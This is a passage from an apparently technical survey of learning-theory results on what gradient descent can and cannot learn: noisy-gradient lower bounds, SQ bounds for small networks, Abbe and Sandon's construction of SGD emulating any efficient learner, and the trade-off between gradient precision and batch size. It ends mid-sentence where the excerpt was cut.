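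A tiny variance is enough to prove that training fails only if the gradients also contain some error, however small. If a computer could store real numbers exactly, a difference of 10⁻¹² would still identify the target, and a cleverly built network might amplify it over many steps.

### Noisy gradient descent

Abbe and Sandon therefore studied gradient descent with random noise. Each step averages the gradients of b fresh examples, with every entry clipped to the range −A to A, and moves the weights by γ times the average. The step then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every weight. They ask the unknown-target question from the introduction, with F as the random target.

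Two quantities control the result. The first is cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two independently drawn targets:

CP = E over F and F′ of (E[F(x) · F′(x)])².

The cross-predictability (CP) equals 1 if the target is always the same function. For a uniformly random parity it is 2⁻ⁿ, because two draws coincide with probability 2⁻ⁿ and are otherwise uncorrelated. On a batch of b samples, uncorrelated functions can appear correlated by chance, which raises the average squared correlation to 1/b + (1 − 1/b)·CP.

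The second quantity is the junk flow, JF, which measures how far the gradients would push the weights if every label were a coin toss. It is the sum, over all T steps of the same noisy training with these random labels, of γ times the root-mean-square length of the gradient. (Abbe and Sandon's formal definition uses the length of the average gradient, which can be zero even when training would succeed. Their proof needs the root-mean-square version.) The junk flow does not depend on the target. With |E| weights and a constant step size, it is at most γTA√|E|.

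The theorem bounds the accuracy of the trained network, averaged over targets and inputs:

accuracy ≤ ½ + (JF / ν) · (1/b + CP)^(1/4).

The proof compares training on the true labels with training on random labels. Random labels contain no information about the target, so a network trained on them has accuracy ½. The true labels can improve on this only if they change the probability distribution of the final weights. After a single step, the two kinds of label give Gaussian distributions over the weights with the same spread ν and slightly different centres. These distributions become harder to tell apart as ν grows or the centres move closer together. The distance between the centres is, on average, at most the size of the gradient step times the fourth root of the batch's cross-predictability. The sum of the step sizes over training is called the junk flow.

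With n = 200, a million weights, A = 1, a step size of 0.01, 100,000 steps and noise of 10⁻⁶, the junk flow is at most a million. With exact population gradients, the fourth root of CP is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the accuracy is at most 50.1%. But the bound is very sensitive to the batch size. With a million examples per batch, the term 1/b makes the right-hand side far larger than 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the accuracy. Batches would need about 10⁶⁰ examples to bring the bound back to 50.1%, although later work on rounded gradients found much smaller batches at which mini-batch SGD reduces to SQ learning.

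For parities and full gradients, Abbe and Sandon replaced the power ¼ with ½ and obtained a cleaner statement. Take any network of polynomial size and any initial weights. Train with

- fewer than 2^(n/10) steps,
- a learning rate of at most 2^(n/10),
- a gradient range A of at most 2^(n/10), and
- noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10).

For all sufficiently large n, the result fails to reach accuracy ½ + 2^(−n/10) on a random parity. The first three limits keep the junk flow below about 2^(3n/10), dividing by the noise level contributes a factor of at most 2^(n/20), and the square root of the cross-predictability is 2^(−n/2). The product is about 2^(−3n/20), which is small enough to stay below 2^(−n/10) after multiplying by a polynomial factor for the size of the network.

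Abbe and Sandon argue that each of these restrictions is needed in some form. A network of unlimited size could contain a separate part for each possible target, and unlimited steps might let the weights reach a good solution by chance. A huge learning rate or gradient range could magnify the weak signal. Without noise, a designer could balance parts of the network at local maxima, so that even a tiny early push would grow into a large change.

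The noise in this theorem is very different from the noise in LPN. It is harmful only because the signal in the averaged gradient is even smaller. If noise of variance 2^(−n/10) were added to the labels instead, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still work. The noise in the theorem was also added for the proof, and the sampling noise of ordinary SGD need not behave the same way.

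Cross-predictability and SQ dimension usually lead to the same conclusion about whether a class is hard to learn, but not always. Abbe and Sandon describe a class that contains all 2ⁿ parities and about 2^(n²) other functions, each of which equals the first input bit on all but n inputs. The parities give the class a very large SQ dimension, so no efficient SQ learner can learn every member. But a function drawn uniformly at random from the class is almost certainly not a parity, so predicting the first bit is nearly always right, and the cross-predictability is close to 1.

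### Products of k coordinates

Degree-k monomials, each the product of k coordinates chosen at random from n, are a middle case between single coordinates and random parities. There are C(n, k) such functions, the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the cross-predictability is 1/C(n, k). For n = 100, that is one in 161,700 when k = 3 and about one in 17 trillion when k = 10.

If k is constant, C(n, k) is a polynomial in n, so a network of polynomial size can have one hidden unit for every candidate. With a cosine as activation function, a single unit computes the product of k inputs as cos(π(k − s)/2), where s is their sum. For the inputs −1, +1 and +1, the sum is 1 and the unit returns cos(π) = −1, which is their product. If all the output weights start at zero, the population gradient is non-zero only for the unit that matches the target, because the other units are uncorrelated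 with the target. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct weight, even with some noise.

If k grows with n, however slowly, and stays below n/2, C(n, k) outgrows every polynomial. The theorem then rules out learning with full gradients whenever the network size, the number of steps, the step size, the gradient range and 1/ν are all polynomial. (The count falls again when k is close to n, and at k = n the only monomial is the full parity, which the designer can build in.) Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent can learn random monomials only when k is constant. They believe that typical image or sound tasks are different because their targets correlate with each other and with simple local features. For example, whether a photograph was taken outdoors correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue.

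### Networks with one hidden layer

Two papers from June 2020 found obstacles similar to those for parities on bit strings when the targets are small neural networks and the inputs are standard Gaussian. These targets may seem closer than parities to the functions that people train networks to fit.

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, built networks that behave like softened parities. For a set S of k positions, the network has 2ᵏ hidden units, one for each pattern of k signs. Each unit adds up the inputs in S with its own pattern of signs and applies the activation function. Its output weight is the product of those signs. For k = 2 and ReLU units, the four units together compute

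( |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| ) / √2,

which is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when they do not. Flipping the sign of any one input in S reverses the sign of the output. Gaussian inputs are symmetric under such flips, so the networks for two different sets are exactly uncorrelated.

With m = 2ᵏ hidden units, there are about n^(log m) such networks. Goel and colleagues proved that learning them to small square loss with correlational queries takes n^Ω(log m) queries, even at tolerances as fine as n^(−Ω(log m)), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. When m grows with n, the number of queries exceeds every polynomial in n. Correlational queries are enough to estimate square-loss gradients, so the bound applies to gradient descent with approximate population gradients on any network, including one much larger than the target.

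The restriction to correlational queries matters here because the labels are real numbers, so queries about y² can give extra information. With ±1 labels, y² is always 1. If the target is the product of d Gaussian coordinates, a learner that uses only correlations has to search through the C(n, d) possible products. But the average of y²·x_i² is 3 if coordinate i is in the product and 1 if it is not, so measuring these n averages accurately enough identifies all the coordinates in the product. Goel and colleagues cite SQ algorithms that use non-correlational queries to learn large families of uncorrelated polynomials efficiently. The existence of many uncorrelated real-valued functions is therefore not enough to rule out general SQ learners.

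The lower bound for general queries is for classification, where the network's output, squeezed into the range −1 to 1, is the mean of a random ±1 label. For these targets, every SQ algorithm needs n^Ω(log m) queries of tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) even to beat guessing by a small margin. This result covers approximate population gradients for any loss computable in polynomial time.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, obtained a stronger correlational bound. For targets with k hidden ReLU units, a learner that reaches some small constant error needs either a tolerance as fine as n^(−Ω(k)) or more than 2^(n^c) queries, for some constant c > 0. The exponent in the tolerance depends on k, where Goel and colleagues had log k. The construction starts from a function of two variables that is uncorrelated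 with every polynomial of degree below k, and applies it to the input's projection onto a random plane in n-dimensional space. Two random planes are almost perpendicular, so the resulting functions have very small correlations with each other.

The cancellation depends on output weights of both signs. When all the output weights are positive, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for k up to about √(log n) and a fixed target error. It measures the correlation of the label with products of pairs of input coordinates. These correlations are positive in the directions the target depends on and zero in the perpendicular directions, so the algorithm can find the relevant directions and then search for the network within them. With weights of both signs, the contributions of different units can cancel, and the correlations may be zero in the relevant directions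 too.

These bounds are unconditional, unlike the cryptographic ones, but they apply only to learners that work with approximate averages, so they do not cover SGD that processes one training example at a time. Goel and colleagues point out that an equally unconditional bound on SGD would require proving that P ≠ NP, because Abbe and Sandon had shown that SGD on a suitable network can carry out any efficient learning algorithm.

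## How SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm

Abbe and Sandon's emulation theorem concerns SGD with one example per step, which the statistical query bounds do not cover. Their preliminary paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), contains an early version of the theorem, and the long version of the paper (2020) contains the full construction.

### The theorem

Fix a distribution over inputs of n bits and a distribution over targets. Suppose that some algorithm sees polynomially many labelled examples, runs in polynomial time and predicts new labels with average accuracy α. Then there is a network of polynomial size that SGD trains to accuracy α − o(1) in polynomially many steps, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The theorem has these conditions:

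- Each step uses one fresh example, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label.
- A polynomial-time procedure constructs the network and its initial weights. They may depend on the algorithm to be imitated, but not on the target.
- The activation function f is specially designed. It equals x³ for x between −1 and 1, is constant at 2 above 3/2 and at −2 below −3/2, and rises smoothly in between.
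- Every input carries two extra coordinates, which are fresh random bits unrelated to the label.

This is a positive answer to the unknown-target question. The proof has to show how to compute with weights that SGD tends to change, and how to make SGD change chosen weights by exactly the right amount.

### A circuit that training cannot change

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT nodes computes the imitated algorithm's next memory state from its current state and the next example. The circuit represents true as +2 and false as −2. An AND node adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. An OR node adds 2 to the sum instead, and a NOT node multiplies its input by −1.

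Every total is at least 2 in absolute value, where f is flat and its derivative is zero. The gradient for every weight in the circuit is therefore zero, so SGD never changes these weights. No gradient passes back through a flat node either, so the circuit can read the memory without altering it.

### Storing a bit in a weight

Each bit of memory has its own chain of six edges, with weights w₁ to w₆, from a constant signal to the output node. The nodes along the chain cube their inputs. The sign of w₁ stores the bit (positive for 0, negative for 1), and the circuit reads the bit from the first node after w₁.

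The circuit opens or closes the chain through a control node connected to the fourth node of the chain. When the control node's value is 2, its edge delivers exactly the negative of the signal that arrives along the chain, so the total is 0. Both x³ and its derivative are zero at 0. No signal then gets through to the output, no gradient comes back, and the stored bit stays as it is. When the control node's value is 0, the chain is open. (The last four edges exist in two versions, one that pushes the output up and one that pushes it down. The circuit opens the version that matches the output it wants.)

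Now suppose that the network outputs +1 and the label is −1. The loss has slope 4 at this output, and the output node itself has slope 3, so the loss rises at a rate of 12 per unit of input to the output node. Let c be the contribution of one open chain to that input. Cubing at the later nodes raises w_i to the power 3^(6−i), so the derivative of c with respect to w_i is 3^(6−i)·c/w_i. To reverse the sign of w_i, SGD must subtract 2w_i, which requires

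γ · 12 · 3^(6−i) · c / w_i = 2w_i.

Setting w_i = 3^(3−i/2)·s, for a small number s, satisfies this equation for all six weights at the same learning rate, γ = s²/(6c). One step of SGD then reverses all six signs. The six reversals cancel out by the end of the chain, so the chain contributes the same amount to the output as before. But the first node has changed sign, and the stored bit has flipped. The opposite error, with output −1 and label +1, has the same effect. If the output is correct, the loss has slope zero and no weight changes.

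The calculation assumes that the output is exactly +1 or −1. Each open chain contributes 1/K in absolute value, for a fixed whole number K, so exactly K chains must be open at every step. The network therefore has K spare chains, and the circuit opens enough of them to bring the total to K. Flipping a spare bit does not affect the computation.

K must be at least 10⁷⁹, because repeated cubing makes the signal extremely small. In the smallest version, the signal is about 1 after the first node, 0.024 after the second, 6 × 10⁻⁸ after the third and about 10⁻⁷⁹ at the output. Abbe and Sandon call the resulting network "impractically large" and note that raising the input to the power 11/9 instead of cubing it would reduce the minimum K to about 1,000. The learning rate in the smallest version is about 10⁷⁵. (The theorem as they state it promises a learning rate that tends to zero, but the rate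 in their proof grows almost in proportion to the size of the circuit.)

### Why the network has to guess

The label is not one of the network's inputs and affects the weights only through the loss. While collecting data, the network therefore outputs one of the random bits, and the circuit prepares the new memory state for the case where the label is the opposite bit. If the label is the opposite bit, the output was wrong, and SGD stores the new state. If the label matches the output, the gradient is zero and the example is lost.

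The random bit is independent of the example, so the network keeps each example with probability ½ and the examples it keeps follow the original distribution. If it always output +1, it would learn only from examples labelled −1, and the imitated algorithm might fail on such a biased sample. Guessing roughly doubles the number of examples needed. The second random bit provides coin tosses for randomised algorithms, which they can store in memory if they need more than one.

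Once the memory holds the result of enough examples, the circuit sends the algorithm's prediction to the output and opens only spare chains, so a wrong prediction flips only spare bits. During data collection, the loss is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its average therefore stays at 2 and improves only when the network switches to predicting.

### Four steps on a parity

For parities, Abbe and Sandon describe a network that stores linear equations and predicts a label as soon as the stored equations determine it. It needs n(n + 1) bits for n equations and about log₂(n + 1) more to count them. For the earlier example with n = 4 and the hidden subset {1, 3, 4}, that is 20 bits plus a three-bit counter, all initially 0. Training might begin like this:

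| Input | Label | Guessed label | Output | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | −1 | −1 | +1 | Stores s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | −1 | +1 | −1 | None, because the output is right |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | Stores s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1 | No guess needed | −1 | None |

In the first step, the circuit finds no stored equations that could determine the label. It takes the guess −1 from the random bit, sets the output to +1 and prepares to store the equation s₁ + s₂ = 1. In memory this equation is the five bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, where the last bit is the right-hand side. Three of these bits have to change from 0 to 1, and the counter has to go from 000 to 001, so the circuit opens four memory chains and K − 4 spare ones. The output is wrong, and the update stores the equation by changing the first weight of each open chain from about +½ to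 −½ (in the smallest version of the network).

In the second step the guess is wrong, so the output is right and the gradient is zero. The network loses the equation s₂ + s₃ = 1 and has to get the missing information from a later example.

The third step stores 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and changes the counter from 001 to 010. This again takes four flips, one of which turns a negative weight back into a positive one. In the fourth step, the circuit finds that the new input is the sum of the two stored inputs. It adds their right-hand sides, gets 1 and outputs −1, which is correct.

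After about 2n examples, the network has usually stored n independent equations and predicts every label correctly. According to Abbe and Sandon, a network of size n² with on the order of log n layers is enough. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that learning parities takes either memory of order n² bits or exponentially many examples. A network with far fewer than n²/log n weights of ordinary precision therefore cannot learn parities without exponentially many examples, even though a two-layer network of that size can represent any parity.

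### Adding noise to every weight

The construction so far relies on exact cancellation. A small error in one weight would leave a closed chain slightly open, and later updates could amplify the error. Abbe and Sandon therefore proved a second theorem for a network that tolerates small errors. If the imitated algorithm uses t examples, SGD on this network still reaches accuracy α − o(1) even when every weight shifts at every step by any amount up to 1/(n²t). The shifts to any one weight then add up to at most 1/n² over training.

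The sturdier network differs in three ways:

- Its activation function is exactly zero on a short interval around zero, so an imperfect cancellation still closes a chain completely.
- Each chain changes at most once, so errors do not build up through repeated flips.
- While collecting data, the network always outputs about ½, which is wrong for either label. One step doubles the weights of an open chain if the label is +1 and multiplies them by −2 if it is −1. The size of the weights then shows that the chain has been used, and the sign of the first weight records the label.

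The network has 2nt chains, one for each combination of a step, an input position and a bit value. At each step the circuit opens the n chains that match the current input, so it stores the whole example and its label. After t examples, the circuit runs the learning algorithm on the stored data in a single pass. This version loses no examples and needs only one random bit per input.

Noise of this size would prevent an SQ learner, or gradient descent on the population loss, from learning parities, because the signal they learn from is exponentially small. Here a single example at least doubles a weight, so noise of 1/n² is small by comparison. The theorem therefore does not depend on storing unlimited information in infinitely precise numbers. However, the proof works only when n exceeds about 10²³, and it uses a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁸³, which does not depend on n.

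### One network for many tasks

In both theorems, the designer has to know which algorithm to imitate. Abbe and Sandon removed this requirement for tasks that some algorithm can learn from nᶜ examples with at most nᶜ computing steps per example, where c is a fixed constant. The network imitates a procedure that tries out many algorithms:

1. List every program of at most log log n bits. There are only about 2 log n of them.
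2. Train each program on nᶜ examples, and interrupt it whenever it takes more than nᶜ steps on one of them.
3. Test all the results on another nᶜ examples and keep the most accurate.

Any particular learning algorithm has a fixed length, so the list includes it once n is large enough. The test picks a program whose accuracy is close to the best on the list. One initialisation therefore works for every task within the budget, including with polynomial noise. But even a ten-bit program joins the list only when n reaches 2¹⁰²⁴.

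Without noise, the designer doesn't need to know how many examples the task requires, as long as the algorithm's memory and prediction time stay below nᶜ. The network can count its mistakes, try to learn only when the count reaches a perfect square, and predict the rest of the time. If the task needs N examples, this method takes roughly N² examples.

Abbe and Sandon's construction also covers computations other than learning. For any polynomial-time computation on a list of labelled examples, they can build a network that gives the answer after SGD has trained it on that list. Predicting the result of training can therefore be as hard as any polynomial-time computation. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) had already shown that gradient descent on very simple models can carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory,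 if someone chooses the data points and presents them repeatedly in a fixed order. That proof puts the program in the data, whereas Abbe and Sandon put it in the initial weights, which lets them use random examples of an unknown target.

### How far this is from ordinary training

Abbe and Sandon describe their choices as "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses their activation function in practice, many nodes lack the usual constant input, and they deliberately set the learning rate so high that each update jumps past the minimum. Running the algorithm directly would take far less computation. They sketch, without proof, how a more normal network might do the same. Its memory weights would start at a local maximum of the loss, so that a tiny push from one example would grow over many small steps until the weight settled at a new value. Most steps would store nothing, to give earlier changes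 time to settle.

The most important difference is that the initial weights contain a complete program. In this construction, SGD learns the target from data, but using a method the designer chose in advance.

The batch size matters too. Suppose a batch contains two examples, and only one of them has a wrong output and opens a certain chain. Averaging halves the change to w₁ from 2w₁ to w₁, so the weight becomes zero and the bit is lost. Doubling the learning rate would fix this case but would turn w₁ into −3w₁ whenever both examples triggered the same flip. Abbe and colleagues later found a different construction for larger batches, which requires sufficiently precise gradients.

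The theorem implies that if an efficient algorithm can learn a task, one cannot prove that SGD fails on it by assuming only that the network size and the number of steps are polynomial. The emulation network satisfies those assumptions and learns the task. An impossibility proof therefore needs a further restriction, for example on the initial weights, the activation function, the batch size or the noise. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn parities.

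### When SGD may change only a few weights

Abbe and Sandon proved two such impossibility results themselves. One limits how many weights change at each step, as in coordinate descent. Suppose that the network has polynomial size and stores each weight in O(log n) bits. If SGD changes only o(n/log n) weights per step (a vanishing fraction of n/log n as n grows), then no initialisation lets it learn a random parity to accuracy ½ + ε within 2^(n/24) steps, for any constant ε > 0. For other targets, the limits depend on the cross-predictability CP. The result then covers at most CP^(−1/24) steps, with o(log(1/CP)/log n) weights changed per step.

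The proof treats each update as a short record of one example. The record lists which weights changed and their new values, using O(log n) bits per changed weight. For parities, the joint distribution of the hidden subset and a record with M possible values differs from independence by at most √M · 2^(−n/4) in total. With n = 100 and a 20-bit record, the difference is at most about 0.00003. Under this bound, a record can reveal much about the subset only if it has about n/2 bits. Short records reveal little because a parity label is useful only together with nearly the whole input. The label and half of the input bits usually look like random coin tosses.

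The limit in the impossibility theorem is close to the threshold at which learning becomes possible. The emulation network can learn parities while changing only O(n) weights per step, and Abbe and Sandon say that storing m bits in each weight would reduce this number to O(n/m). With m of order log n, that matches the theorem's limit up to a constant factor. Raz's theorem restricts total memory, whereas this theorem allows any polynomial amount and restricts how much of it each example can change.

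### When there is more noise

The other result allows SGD to change every weight but adds Gaussian noise to the initial weights and to each update. It is among the main results of Abbe and Sandon (2023), in *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, the journal version of the work. Let |E| be the number of weights, and let B be a bound on the first three derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The initial noise has variance of order (|E|γB/n)², and the noise at each step has variance of order |E|³γ³B³/n². The long version gives an explicit bound for random parities after T steps:

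accuracy ≤ ½ + 2p + T · ( 360|E|⁴B²γ² / (πn) + 7(e/4)^(n/4) ).

Here p is the probability that, at some point in training, some derivative exceeds B at the current weights or at weights close to them. As with full gradients, the derivatives need a limit because large ones would magnify each step.

The noise spreads the weights over a range that is wide compared with the effect of one example. A single step therefore shifts this distribution only slightly, and on average over the examples the shift is nearly the same for a parity as for random labels. Even so, at low learning rates the noise added at each step is much smaller than the gradient step, because its standard deviation shrinks like γ^(3/2) while the gradient step shrinks like γ.

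At low learning rates, one would normally expect training to take a number of steps proportional to 1/γ. The term with γ² then shrinks in proportion to γ, and the accuracy falls towards ½ + 2p. But for a network of realistic size, the learning rate has to be extremely low for the bound to be informative. With a million weights, n = 1,000, B = 1, p = 0 and T = 1/γ, the bound is below 51% only if γ is less than about 10⁻²⁵. The bound doesn't limit the emulation network's accuracy, because that network uses a few very large steps, for which the right-hand side is greater than 1.

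## Gradient precision against batch size

The construction for single-example SGD works because one example can change a weight greatly. In a larger batch, rounding may hide a single example's share of the average gradient. Abbe and colleagues showed that SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from random examples, whatever the batch size, if the rounding is fine enough. With coarse rounding and large batches, it is no stronger than a statistical query learner.

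### SGD with rounded gradients

The model being trained can be any function f_w(x) with p adjustable weights that has a gradient at almost every w. Neural networks are a special case. Inputs are strings of n bits, labels are 0 or 1, and the loss is the square loss. The designer chooses the model, the distribution of the initial weights and the step size γ. Training then repeats five operations T times:

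1. Draw a fresh batch of b labelled examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example, and clip every entry to the range −1 to 1.
3. Average the b clipped gradients.
4. Replace each entry of the average by a multiple of ρ that differs from it by at most 3ρ/4, and call the result g.
5. Replace w by w − γg.

Clipping gives ρ a fixed scale. Without it, a designer could multiply all gradients by a huge factor and make the rounding error negligible. A spacing of ρ = 2⁻ᵈ corresponds to d bits of precision. All arithmetic in this model is exact except for the rounding of gradients.

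Step 4 sometimes allows two answers. With ρ = 1/8, an average of 0.27 must be rounded to 0.25, but an average of 0.30 may be rounded to either 0.25 or 0.375. This represents a computer that computes the average with an error of up to ρ/4 and then rounds to the nearest multiple of ρ, so the last bit of the result is unreliable.

SGD achieves error ε if the expected loss of the final model, over the initial weights and the batches, is at most ε even when every rounding choice is the worst one allowed. This requirement strengthens the positive theorems, which hold for any rounding rule within the limits, but weakens the negative theorem, because a network that relied on one particular rounding rule might do better.

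### Four theorems

A sample-based learner is any procedure that takes m random examples and r random bits and outputs a predictor. One kind of learner can imitate another, with extra error δ, if for every method of the other kind it has a method whose error is at most δ higher on every distribution of labelled examples. Abbe and colleagues proved four results of this form, in which C stands for a constant:

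| Result | Condition | Cost of the imitation | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD imitates a sample-based learner that uses m examples | bρ < 1/8 | T = O(mn/δ) steps and r + O(T(n + log b)) weights | δ |
| A sample-based learner imitates SGD | None | Tb examples | None |
| An SQ learner imitates SGD | bρ² > C log(Tp/δ) | Tp queries of tolerance ρ/8 | δ |
| SGD imitates an SQ learner that makes k queries of tolerance τ | ρ = τ/16, with any b | About k·C log(k/δ)/(bτ²) steps, and at least k | δ |

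These statements put no limit on computing time. Each also has an efficient version, in which polynomial-time learners correspond to SGD on networks of polynomial size. In the efficient versions where SGD imitates another learner, the network uses a special piecewise-linear activation function with five pieces, and imitating a sample-based learner also requires ρ < 1/12.

The condition bρ < 1/8 is the same for every sample-based learner that SGD imitates, so a batch size of b = 1 and a precision of ρ = 1/16, or four bits, are always enough. A harder task needs more steps and a larger network, but not finer gradients. Doubling the batch size requires one more bit of precision. Because the imitation works on every distribution, it also covers noisy labels and weak learning.

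If bρ stays below 1/8, SGD on polynomial-size networks can therefore learn exactly the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples. If bρ² grows faster than log n, and the numbers of steps and weights stay polynomial, SGD can learn only what SQ learners can, so it cannot learn parities.

### Storing averages in weights

The proofs use an intermediate model called mini-batch statistical queries. The learner submits p functions of an example at once, each with values between −1 and 1. The oracle draws a fresh batch of b examples and returns p numbers, each within τ of the corresponding average over that batch. An ordinary SQ oracle returns population averages instead. A mini-batch answer differs from the population average by a sampling error of about 1/√b plus an arbitrary error of up to τ.

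SGD is a learner of this kind, since the p gradient entries are p averages over the same batch. If the answers are accurate to ρ/4, rounding them to the nearest multiples of ρ adds an error of at most ρ/2, so the total error stays within the permitted 3ρ/4.

Conversely, SGD can carry out such queries by storing the answers in its weights. Suppose the learner wants the batch average of a function that equals φ(x) on examples with label 0 and is zero on examples with label 1. Take the model

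f_w(x) = 1 − w·φ(x)

with w = 0. It outputs 1 on every input, so examples with label 1 have no loss and a zero gradient. On an example with label 0, the derivative of the loss is −φ(x). One step of size 1 therefore makes w equal to the desired average, up to rounding. In a batch of four with one example labelled 1 and three labelled 0, on which φ equals 1, 1 and 0, the weight becomes 0.5. For queries about label 1, the model starts from an output of 0 instead. The learner alternates between the two kinds of query.

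In the single-example construction, averaging over a batch could erase a stored bit. Here the weight is meant to hold an average, and the learner uses its value to decide what to do.

A full training run needs separate weights for the answers of each round, and the weights must also record the current round. Abbe and colleagues add one "clock" weight per round and shift the model's output by 2ρ so that it never equals a label. Every example then pushes the current clock weight in the same direction, and the weight moves by at least ρ in its round. The clock weights determine which query comes next. The shift increases the error in each stored answer to at most 3ρ, which is below τ if ρ = τ/4.

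In the network version, the circuit that chooses the queries stays on flat parts of the activation function, as in the single-example construction. The step size is 1 or 2, whereas the earlier construction needed about 10⁷⁵.

### Extracting one example from averages

If a function takes only the values 0 and 1, its average over a batch of b examples is a multiple of 1/b. If an answer is within τ of this average and τ < 1/(2b), rounding the answer to the nearest multiple of 1/b gives the exact average, and so the number of examples on which the function is 1. For example, with b = 4 and τ = 0.1, an answer of 0.68 rounds to 0.75, or three examples out of four. Since ρ = τ/4, the condition τ < 1/(2b) is equivalent to ρ < 1/(8b).

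Exact counts of the ones in each bit position do not determine the examples in the batch. For example, the pairs {101, 110} and {100, 111} both have two ones in the first position and one in each of the others. The counts reveal a complete string only when no other string is counted. The sample-extraction procedure therefore counts only strings that begin with a given prefix, and lengthens the prefix until exactly one string in a batch matches.

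At each step the learner asks how many strings in a fresh batch match the current prefix. For every later position, it also asks how many of the matching strings have a 1 there. What it does next depends on the number of matches:

- If no string matches, it tries again with a new batch.
- If exactly one string matches, each of the other counts is 0 or 1, and together they spell out the rest of the string. The learner returns it.
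- If several strings match, the learner adds one bit to the prefix. It chooses 1 with probability equal to the share of matching strings that continue with 1. If the prefix is now complete, it returns it, and otherwise it continues with a new batch.

In this run, each batch contains four three-bit strings. The first bit of each string is the label and the other two are the input. The learner receives only the counts.

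| Step | Fresh batch | Prefix | Counts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011, 100, 101, 110 | None | 4 match, 3 continue with 1 | Adds 1 (probability ¾) |
| 2 | 001, 010, 101, 110 | 1 | 2 match, 1 continues with 1 | Adds 1 (probability ½) |
| 3 | 000, 011, 100, 101 | 11 | 0 match | Tries again |
| 4 | 001, 010, 100, 111 | 11 | 1 matches, and its last bit is 1 | Returns 111 |

The learner has obtained the input (1, 1) with label 1. Because it chooses the bits at random, the returned string has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. If a fraction q of all examples with the current prefix continue with 1, the share within a batch is also q on average, so the learner adds a 1 with probability q. Always adding the more common bit would make common examples too frequent.

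The procedure takes at most 10(n + 1) steps on average. While matches are common, the learner needs at most eight steps on average to draw a batch that contains a match. Once the expected number of matches falls to 1/5 or less, at least 80% of batches with a match have exactly one, so the procedure usually ends soon. Alternating between the two labels doubles the number of steps.

After extracting m examples, the learner can run any sample-based algorithm on them. To learn a parity on 100 bits, Gaussian elimination needs about 120 examples, which SGD can extract in at most 242,400 steps on average. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the proof uses Markov's inequality and allows 24 million steps. With b = 256, those steps use about 6 billion examples to recover 120, which is very wasteful but still polynomial.

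Abbe and colleagues suggest that sample extraction may also matter for privacy, where averages over a batch are supposed to protect the individuals in it.

### When each batch answers only one question

Sample extraction depends on making several queries about the same batch. An earlier model called honest SQ prevents this by drawing a fresh batch for each query. Every query has a one-bit answer on each example, and the oracle returns the exact average over the batch. Yang (2002), in *New Lower Bounds for Statistical Query Learning*, proved that weakly learning a class of SQ dimension d in this model takes time of order at least d/log d. For parities, d is 2ⁿ, so the time is exponential even though the averages are exact.

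The last step of the run above shows why: the learner knew that one string matched the prefix and that its last bit was 1 because both counts came from the same batch. Counts from separate batches would have described different strings. A learner restricted in this way can collect bits from many examples but cannot assemble a complete example, which Gaussian elimination requires.

Boix-Adserà (2020), in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, describes the simplest honest oracle, which draws one example per query and returns a single bit. A learner can approximate the answer to an ordinary statistical query by averaging enough of these bits. Boix-Adserà cites earlier work showing that a learner cannot do much better than this with the honest oracle, so honest and ordinary queries are roughly equally powerful.

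SGD normally avoids this restriction because all p gradient entries come from the same batch, but a similar limit applies if it updates only one weight per step. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, using a different kind of rounding that reduces each example's derivative to d bits before averaging. To learn an unknown parity of k bits out of n with error at most ¼, such training needs on the order of √C(n, k)/2ᵈ examples in total, regardless of the batch size. For n = 100, k = 50 and d = 8, that is about 10¹² examples. The bound becomes trivial when d reaches about 48 bits, which matches the threshold of about n/2 bits in Abbe and Sandon's result for SGD that changes few weights per step.

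### When rounding hides the batch

For large batches, the proof that SGD is no stronger than SQ learning compares batch averages with population averages. For a function with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two differ by more than η:

P(difference > η) ≤ 2·exp(−η²b/2).

Training involves Tp such averages, one for each weight at each step. If

bρ² ≥ 128·ln(4Tp/δ),

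then with high probability every batch average is within ρ/8 of its population average. An SQ answer of tolerance ρ/8 is then within ρ/4 of the batch average, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of ρ gives a permitted gradient. An SQ learner can therefore run the whole training procedure itself, using SQ answers in place of batch gradients. Since SGD has to succeed with every permitted rounding, it has to succeed with these gradients too, although they contain no trace of the particular examples in the batch.

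The argument relies on that worst-case requirement. Ordinary rounding to the nearest multiple is only one of the permitted rules, and the theorem does not prove that SGD with this rule is limited to SQ learning. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) object more broadly that SQ-based limits usually assume adversarial or specially structured gradient errors, which do not resemble the sampling noise of standard SGD.

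In the other direction, SGD can simulate an SQ learner at any batch size by repeating each query on several batches and averaging the stored answers. Averaging reduces the sampling error, so even b = 1 works. It may not reduce the rounding errors, because they could all be in the same direction, so ρ still has to be small relative to τ.

The two thresholds are far apart. For b = 256, imitating every sample-based learner requires ρ below 1/2048. The coarsest power of two that qualifies is 1/4096, or 12 bits. At this precision, the SQ limit applies only to batches of about 67 billion examples or more, for a model with a million weights, 100,000 steps and δ = 0.01. The same calculation for other precisions gives:

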